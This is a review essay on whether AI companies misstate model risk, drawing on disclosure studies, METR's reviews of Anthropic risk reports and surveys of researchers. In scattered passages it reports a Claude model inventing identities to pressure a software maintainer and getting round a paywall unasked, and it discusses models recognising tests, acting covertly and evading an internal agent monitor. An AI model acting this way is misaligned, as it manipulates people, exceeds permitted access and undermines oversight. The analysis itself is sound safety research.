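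Nine of the 12 companies track only two to four kinds of danger. These are usually weapons, hacking and loss of control, as Silva also notes, along with harmful manipulation. Most companies don't explain why they leave out other kinds. Cohere says it excludes self-replicating AI because research on its likelihood is still immature. None of the companies commits to a process for finding kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet.

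Two of the frameworks cover more than catastrophic risk. Silva notes that the chipmaker NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use, including discrimination. Cohere ranked last partly because the criteria were designed around catastrophic risk.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promised, but did not assess whether the promises were adequate or kept. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a system card after committing to share test results. Stelling's organisation, SaferAI, discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study scored Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company has since replaced.

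Even when companies test for a danger, they often leave out details that readers need. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the chemical and biological tests in the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues chose these cards because they were among the most detailed available. They compared what the cards reported about each test with STREAM, a checklist that McCaslin had helped write, which lists what an outsider needs to know to judge a test.

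Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one card, another 8 were partly met by at least one, and the remaining 7 were met by none. No card gave an example question from a test or specified what result would have changed the company's conclusion. The most thoroughly reported test in each card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4, and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

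Some of the missing details would have made the models look more dangerous. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59 percent on a test of solving problems in a virology laboratory, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI used an easy version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. On a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The test's creators published their recommendation to use the harder version only after OpenAI's report, and STREAM came out after all three system cards, so the omissions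 are better evidence of weak reporting habits than of an attempt to hide anything.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made the broadest count of evaluations of present harms. They read 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (a detailed one) on seven subjects. Half of the developers' reports included something on hateful or culturally sensitive content. About 41 percent covered environmental costs, 33 percent bias and 17 percent privacy. Only 8 percent covered the treatment of the workers who label data and moderate content.

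Outsiders' evaluations scored 2.64 on average, compared with 0.77 for developers' reports. Part of this gap comes from the method. Reuel and colleagues found the outside papers by searching for each subject, so a developer's report received a zero if it ignored the environment, while an outside paper on bias did not. None of the outside sources covered labour, because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms.

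Reporting on the environment fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Reporting on bias also declined overall, though it recovered somewhat in the third quarter of 2025. Meta, for instance, described its bias tests in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models to find out why. One said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that companies often ran such tests only to help sell a product, improve business results or satisfy a regulator. Another said that companies kept quiet about their environmental impact to avoid looking bad. A third said that most social harms lacked good tests. The lack of tests could plausibly explain why companies say little about labour, but it doesn't explain well why they are silent on environmental impact, which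 several of them used to report.

### Comparing companies

If an outlook common in effective altruism causes companies to neglect present harms, companies with strong ties to the movement should report on these harms less than others. Anthropic has the strongest ties of the large developers, judging by its early investors, its staff and their attendance at the movement's conferences. OpenAI's ties are weaker but include an early grant from Open Philanthropy. The table shows the scores out of 3 that Reuel and colleagues gave these two companies and eight others. The last column gives the average score across all seven subjects, including three that the table omits.

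| Company | Releases | Bias | Environment | Privacy | Labour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.51 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Google | 15 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 8 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Cohere | 6 | 1.83 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Microsoft | 8 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.70 |
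| Alibaba | 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Mistral | 11 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| xAI | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's average of 0.51 is slightly below the industry's 0.56. Google and Meta scored much higher, as the critics would predict. But Alibaba, the French company Mistral and xAI scored lower, and no one claims that effective altruists run them. The eight companies with weaker ties to effective altruism than OpenAI range from 0 to 1.30, so something other than those ties must explain most of the variation. All ten companies scored poorly on labour. Causes that affect every company, such as cost, law, the difficulty of measurement and fear of bad publicity, explain this better than an outlook that only some of them hold.

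A company's stated priorities also poorly predict what it reports. Cohere ranked last for its safety framework but near the top for what it reports. NVIDIA's framework covers discrimination, yet its two releases averaged 0.07 and scored zero on bias.

The existing data can't support a firm conclusion. Only one of the companies has strong ties to the AI safety community, and it contributed only nine releases. The companies also differ in size, home country and whether they let anyone download their models. Sorting them by their ties takes judgement, since Google DeepMind also had early links to the community. The scores cover only what companies published, so a company that tested for bias but didn't publish the results would score zero.

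Outlook could also have influenced every company at once through shared rules. All 12 companies in the framework study had pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework. If people worried about extinction influenced what governments and companies agreed there, Amazon might now watch for the same dangers as Anthropic even if nobody at Amazon shares that worry. Comparing companies would not reveal that influence.

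Reuel and colleagues covered ten models released from 2018 to 2021, before any company had a safety framework, and nine scored zero on labour. Safety frameworks therefore can't have caused that gap. The decline in environmental reporting is harder to interpret, because it happened at about the time that safety became more prominent and competition between AI companies intensified.

A better study than any of these would record each company's ties before looking at its tests. It would also count tests for both catastrophic and everyday harms at every release, and follow the same companies as their staff and investors change.

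### From counts to priorities

The number of papers on a subject is a poor measure of the effort that goes into it. Silva counted about 24 safety papers that studied people and about 2,158 that did not. If each study of people cost $300,000 and each of the others cost $1,000, as the two interviewees estimated, the studies of people would make up about 1 percent of the papers and 77 percent of the spending. Those estimates are too rough to describe the real budget, and the lower one evidently leaves out salaries. But even if both kinds of research received equal funding, there would still be far fewer studies of people.

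Counts of what companies disclose have a similar weakness. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard form for presenting test results, warns that developers may treat a high completeness score as evidence of good testing, when it shows only that they filled in the documentation. A company could score 3 out of 3 by fully describing a useless test of bias.

Even a perfect count could not show how researchers should divide their time. Silva found 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination, 254 that focused on race, and 28 on scheming, control, dangerous capabilities and biological risk. Silva thinks race gets too little attention, but someone who fears an AI catastrophe could use the same data to argue that the last group of topics is the most neglected. Delaney and colleagues say their own count can't by itself identify the best use of funding, which also depends on how promising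 each line of research is and whether it might do harm.

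## Outside reviews of company risk claims

Checking whether a company describes its own evidence fairly takes more than counting topics. Someone has to see the private evidence and compare it with the public text. A few outside reviewers have done this, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are the longest series.

A reader of a public risk report can judge whether its argument makes sense, but only a reviewer who has seen the private version can also judge whether the company left out a damaging result. METR takes no money from AI companies but relies on them for access. A reader who thinks this makes METR lenient has reason to give its criticisms more weight than its agreement, while one who thinks METR is alarmist has reason to do the opposite.

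### From agreement to doubt

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, concluded that there was a very low, though "not fully negligible", risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that help cause a catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was one of its four authors. Evan Hubinger, one of its two internal reviewers, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, so people who fear future AI can evidently still sign a reassuring report about current models.

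METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the risk report's conclusion. The reviewers read the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review, interviewed key employees, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. They thought Anthropic's redactions were justified. Their main objection was that the model Claude Opus 4 might pursue bad aims without writing out any reasoning that a person could catch, so Anthropic may have been overconfident about what its tests would reveal.

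Anthropic fixed many problems during METR's review. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of which were new. Readers who see only published reports will therefore underestimate how many errors the companies' first drafts contained.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) makes two major objections. Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in tests because it noticed they were tests, and Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of what the model could do on its own. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which was evidence Anthropic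 did not have when it released the model.

The private correspondence also revealed an error that had made a model look more dangerous than it probably was. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task when told to. It later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained mistakes.

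METR's next review, in May 2026, was the most critical. It covered a section in the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on the risk that AI could automate scientific research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. Anthropic rated this risk very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models, relying mainly on the survey of 16 employees described earlier.

METR obtained the survey questions. The most important one was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 percent would all have chosen it, so choosing that answer does not show that someone thought the chance was very low.

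Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". Anthropic could more accurately have reported that, after the follow-up, 15 participants thought the chance was below 50 percent and one had not answered.

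The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the introduction told staff that the survey was a main input for "ruling out" the capability, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, though it saw only summaries of those conversations.

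All these flaws made the model look less capable. Kunda's theory of motivated reasoning would predict this, but a hurried survey by people who thought the answer was obvious could have had the same flaws. The answer seems to have been right. METR accepted that the risk was very low because its own tests supported that conclusion and no one had reported the model automating a major field of research in months of public use. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone.

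METR rated the main claims in each of these reports. The table counts the ratings, using the updated version of the May review.

| Review | Claims rated | Significant problems in the reasoning | Full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | 16 | 3 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| Automated research section, May 2026 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The share of Anthropic's claims that METR rated as having significant reasoning problems rose from about a fifth to more than half, though METR agreed with the overall conclusion every time. METR may have become stricter, and its choice of which claims to rate may have affected the share. Anthropic's task also became harder, because showing that a model can't do something dangerous is easy when the model is weak and much harder once it passes tests for dangerous abilities.

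### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its August *Risk Report* (2026) on August 14. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review of it for people in computer security, the report is 186 pages long, and two of its four risk ratings were worse than before, although none was above "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

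Anthropic also listed ways this assessment might be too optimistic. For example, models might be better at covert action, or recognise tests more often, than it believed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company concedes versions of his objections at several points but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's October review as relatively lightweight because it was based only on the internal version of the report. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions. Such a veto can still skew the published record, since the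 harshest reviews might never appear.

The other review, published on 5 November, covered automated research and drew on far more private information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

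Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in this project or see the unredacted assessment. Under Anthropic's policy, the company must observe or expect its models to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

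In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported to investors that the company believed the work was not yet moving twice as fast.

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts METR's finding that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

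Anthropic's public statement was an unqualified "not yet", which matched its central estimate, but the company privately considered the question open. If the best estimate is 1.97 and the likely errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46 percent. If Anthropic's suspicion that the estimate was too high brings it down to 1.8, the chance is still about 25 percent.

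A reader could also take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a speed-up of 1.2 or 1.9 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

Commercial secrecy could explain why Anthropic left out the indicator behind the 1.97. It explains the "not yet" less well, because "close to 2, and possibly above it" would have told competitors little more. Anthropic had a reason to prefer the firmer wording, since a factor of 2 was its own warning threshold. Still, it gave METR the document that made the comparison possible, which would be strange if it were trying to hide the difference.

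Anthropic's public statements later moved closer to the private one. According to Mowshowitz, a system card in late September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and another gave about 1.7. In early November, Cotra reports, the company wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR thought it might already have done so in July.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

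On the same day as its review, METR published a separate estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to the article, they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

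They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them, and the team was not unanimous.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But the interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fitted about equally well.

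When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because its models are less tuned to these tests than other companies' models. The starting period also matters. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, a return to its normal pace would look like acceleration.

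METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the current acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. On a simple reading, this leaves it unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times the old one. Anthropic has then crossed the threshold if AI only has to be the main cause of the doubling, but not if AI has to account for all of it. Cotra reads the policy the first way and thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

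In informal polls, employees gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it measures how fast employees work rather than overall progress. In Cotra's simple model of research, testing ideas also takes computing power, so making researchers 4 times faster only doubles the rate at which they find better methods. Staff might need to work 10 times faster to sustain twice the overall progress for several months. By this reasoning, a company could report large gains in productivity and a much smaller gain in progress without contradicting itself.

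News reports gave the estimate with fewer qualifications. AP (2026) said in its summary that Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says it is unclear how well the finding applies to more complex work.

### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can't properly check METR's conclusion in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's opening statement. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but not key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. It warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

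Earlier redactions had mattered far less. In the March review, METR examined five redacted passages and found that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic and told the public little about the risk. METR thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage, and should have cited operational security as well as public safety as its reason for redacting another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing else important to its conclusions.

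The change may be due to the subject. Evidence of how a company doubled its rate of progress could be far more useful to a competitor than evidence that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as agreeing with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledging that the redactions made them harder to check. The theory above predicted this problem with trade secrets.

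The redactions don't clearly favour one side. Cotra and Mowshowitz both think the missing evidence supports acceleration. If they are right, removing it made an alarming finding look weaker than it was. But METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions don't fit well with the theory that Anthropic exaggerates to attract investors, because the company withheld evidence that its models were improving quickly two weeks before its shares began trading, although the headline finding still became public.

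Other details of the process give reason to suspect that METR was under pressure to be lenient. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. However, METR did publish its doubts about Anthropic's threshold just before the company went public.

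### Disclosures that hurt the company

Companies also reveal errors that no outsider had found. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for contractors' exchanges with its models for eleven months. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) gives the total, which works out to roughly 400,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote its February report, so it later revised that report's verdict on the relevant risk to a less favorable one.

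The February report's conclusion had therefore been too reassuring. METR's review could not have caught the error because METR had not looked at the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons.

The disclosure is evidence against deliberate concealment, at least by those who wrote the August report. It also distinguishes between theories better than most alarming news does. If a company announces that its model is frighteningly capable, a sceptic can call the warning an advertisement. But leaving a filter off for eleven months makes Anthropic look careless without making its product look powerful, and the company admitted it while preparing to sell shares.

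Some other admissions are more ambiguous. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer during a UK government test. The company also confirmed that Claude had, without being asked, got around a paywall to collect vote counts in Georgia. Both incidents are embarrassing, but they also suggest a resourceful model, so the advertising theory could explain the admissions too.

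A company may also disclose a problem because it expects the news to come out anyway. Anthropic probably couldn't have kept the government test secret, because too many people had been involved. That explanation is less convincing for the filters, because they involved the company's own systems and contractors. An employee could still have leaked the story, though.

### Other reviewers and other companies

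Not all outside critics think Anthropic is too reassuring. The company once reported that its Mythos model had made staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI was very unlikely to have been as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. If it were that useful, AI would be on course to reach dangerous abilities much sooner than the writer expected.

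A forum post by wunan quotes a reader who reacted similarly to a system card in which heavy users of the model reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean above 3x. The reader suspected that these figures were inflated, and another commenter pointed to earlier METR research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. The reader also complained that Anthropic had given very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration. If both criticisms are right, the card overstated the model's usefulness and did too little to show that it was safe.

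Forum users have also repeated METR's most common verdict, that the conclusion is right but the argument for it is poor. Mahajan accepts Anthropic's overall view of the biological risk from Claude Opus 5 but calls the reasoning "deeply flawed". Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on nearly every automated test, and Anthropic had not run the slower studies with human participants because it lacked time. Anthropic still judged that Opus 5 was probably less dangerous than Mythos 5, partly because an early version had done worse on one long biological task. A company racing to release models will often lack time, and here the missing studies were the ones that could have contradicted its judgement.

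Other companies' reports have similar problems. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, reviewed reports from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Stein-Perlman mainly objected that models often did well on tests of dangerous biological and hacking skills, yet the companies called them safe without explaining why those scores were reassuring. Stein-Perlman also thought the companies underestimated their models' abilities because they did too little to bring them out fully. The review relied on public documents, so it could show gaps in the companies' arguments but not whether private evidence would have filled them.

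The timing of a risk report can matter as much as its content. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in late March 2025 but did not publish a model card until mid-April, although it had pledged to publish reports on significant new models. Google said the first release was experimental, but people were already using the model. For about three weeks, outsiders had no card against which to check the company's judgement, though the delay doesn't show that the risk was higher than Google thought.

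METR has also worked with OpenAI. A progress report by METR (2025) says that by November 2025 it had assessed the risk from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before OpenAI released the model, and had published a summary of its advice on the risk assessment for another model, gpt-oss-120b. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the ones affecting systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

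Anthropic appears in this record more often than its rivals partly because it gave METR so much to review. A company that shows reviewers nothing will have no such errors on record, so the number of known errors is a poor way to rank companies by honesty.

### The direction of the errors

The table lists the clearest cases in which a reviewer or the company itself found that a statement about risk was wrong or went beyond the evidence. An error is too reassuring if it made a model look less dangerous than the evidence justified, and too alarming if it made the model look more dangerous or capable.

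| Anthropic's statement | Problem | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning | Overconfident about simple kinds of reasoning | Too reassuring |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from tests | The model may notice that it is being tested | Too reassuring |
| Opus 4.6 is much better at secret side tasks | The model probably did worse than reported | Too alarming |
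| No survey participant thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold | One participant never directly answered | Too reassuring |
| February's rating for a biological misuse risk | Filters had been off for contractors | Too reassuring |
| AI has not yet doubled the speed of research | Anthropic privately thought it plausible that it had | Too reassuring |
| Mythos makes staff four times as productive | An outside researcher thinks this very unlikely | Too alarming, if the critic is right |
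| Opus 5 is probably less dangerous than Mythos 5 in biology | Similar or better scores, and no studies with people | Too reassuring |

Six of the eight errors were too reassuring. Including Reed and colleagues' two examples from the previous section (Google's missing comparison with experts and OpenAI's easy version of a virology test) would make it eight of ten. If each error independently had a 50 percent chance of being too reassuring, eight or more of ten would be too reassuring about 5 percent of the time. But most of the errors come from one company and several concern the same model, so they aren't independent, and the pattern is weaker evidence than the 5 percent figure suggests.

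The way people looked for errors also makes this result more likely. A risk report usually argues that the risk is low, so a flaw in the argument will usually make the risk look lower than it should. Reviewers also mostly looked for dangers that the company had missed. The two errors that made the risk look higher were found because Anthropic corrected its own test, in one case, and because a critic doubted that Anthropic's model was as useful as the company claimed, in the other.

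With those allowances, the reviews support a mild form of the claim that companies understate the risk of their own models. Anthropic was often more confident than its evidence justified, but as far as METR could tell, it did not call a dangerous model safe. METR agreed with the overall rating in all its reviews of Anthropic's reports, and the filter gap is the only error in the table that led the company to change a published rating. Honest overconfidence explains most of the cases about as well as motivated reasoning does. The "factor of 2" is harder to explain as an honest mistake, because the company had written down its doubts in one version of the report and left them out of the other.

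The reviews offer little support for the claim that companies exaggerate danger in these documents. They can't rule out exaggeration in speeches, essays or testimony, which METR did not review. A fairer count would need a reviewer with the same private access who searched just as hard for dangers the company had overstated.

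## Surveys, forecasts and people without a financial stake

Alexander argues that money doesn't explain the alarm about AI. If it did, people with no financial stake would be less worried than people in the industry, and the industry's leaders would have started to worry only once doing so was profitable. He argues that neither is true, citing a survey of researchers, old records of what one company founder believed, and a list of people who quit AI companies and then warned about them.

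### What AI researchers told Grace

The survey is the 2024 round of a series that Katja Grace leads at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The project's paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, reports that the respondents had published at top AI venues, and Alexander adds that most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity or disempowering it just as badly and permanently, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to get higher priority.

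The 2023 round used nearly the same questions and had more respondents, 2,778. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 68 percent thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of them gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. So Alexander's "over half" isn't necessarily a rise, because one wording had already produced 51 percent a year earlier.

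Wording can also make answers inconsistent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists three versions of the extinction question, each given to a different random group. The median was 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances, 10 percent for the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI, and 5 percent for the same outcome caused by AI advances within the next 100 years. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because any catastrophe that comes from losing control of AI is also caused by AI. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives a median chance of 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome, while another team had got 2 percent with a similar question.

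One experiment found a far bigger effect. The experimenters showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to estimate extinction risk in the form "1 in X". These estimates were nearly a million times lower than those people gave in percentages. Grace replies that this result has been found only once, and that someone who means 0.0001 percent would type 0 or 1, not 5. That seems right for most respondents. The many answers of 10 percent or more also seem unlikely to mean "almost never".

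The survey is therefore good evidence that many AI researchers take extinction seriously, but poor evidence of how likely it is. AI Impacts makes a similar point about its results, and adds that respondents may have been thinking of disempowerment or other disasters more often than literal extinction.

### Who answered

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15 percent took part. A commenter on Grace's (2024) *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suspected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI risk hadn't bothered to open it. Self-selection can have large effects. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard on AI and extinction asked their audience a similar question, the mean answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the AI researchers (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

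AI Impacts took more care than that, giving the topic in its invitation as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and paying respondents, typically $50. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so enthusiasts for AI safety can't have produced the headline figure.

Sceptics who refused to take part could still have skewed the results. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10 percent of non-respondents had stayed away for reasons connected with their opinions. If all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents were like the respondents, the median for everyone invited would be the answer at about the 45th percentile of actual responses. On at least one of the extinction questions, that answer is still 5 percent. The assumption about the other non-respondents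 is the weak one, since 85 percent of those invited never answered.

AI Impacts also has ties to the community whose independence the survey is supposed to show. It has received grants from Open Philanthropy, and in 2022 it sent some invitations under the logo of MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded. Grace says money for this work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please a funder. Grace also says the choice of logo made no systematic difference to the response rate.

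### Universities and companies

One way to test whether company money makes researchers more worried about AI is to compare researchers in companies with those in universities. AI Impacts did this in 2023 and found that the median estimate of the risk was at least 5 percent in both groups. The medians may still differ above that level, but the result rules out the possibility that only industry researchers are worried.

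A second survey is slight evidence against the charge of exaggeration. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers online, 77 percent of them at universities or research organisations. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7 percent, compared with 4 percent of others), and almost none named the environment.

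However, academics can also have a financial stake. More than half of the AI professors whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could determine had received money from companies. Neither survey separated academics with company grants from those without.

O'Donovan and colleagues are better known for finding that only 3 percent of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" were about existential risk. Malicious use came first, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Adding the answers about alignment and control and about human disempowerment to those about existential risk brings the total to at most 8.4 percent.

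Grace's survey, which ran the same year, asked a different question, so the two results need not conflict. A researcher can think there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Each team's question also suits its outlook. Grace asked for a probability of extinction and got a number that attracts press coverage. O'Donovan and colleagues, who complain that AI safety research favours speculative risks over immediate ones, let each respondent name only one worry and called the 3 percent "a corrective".

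The teams also disagree about response rates. AI Impacts compares its own 15 percent with 4 percent for the rival survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, who report 7.6 percent. They invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 were included in the analysis. The 7.6 percent includes everyone who started, while the 4 percent includes only those whose answers were used. AI Impacts' 15 percent includes anyone who entered an answer, so the fair comparison is closer to 15 percent against 7.6 percent, both of which are low.

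About half of O'Donovan's respondents thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most things, was inevitable. Of these, 5 percent worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. People can evidently share a belief that makes both the danger and the promise of AI look large without sharing an employer or a funder. Agreement among independent experts is weaker evidence if they started from the same assumption, though the assumption may be correct.

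Opinion may have moved since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Researchers could favour this policy because of concerns about jobs or misuse as well as extinction.

### Warnings from before the companies existed

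Alexander's strongest historical evidence is a 62-page record of a conversation on 27 October 2013, in which Dario Amodei, Yudkowsky and others discussed how to reduce the danger of superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't work in technology, so he can't have been trying to sell a chatbot or shape the rules for his own industry.

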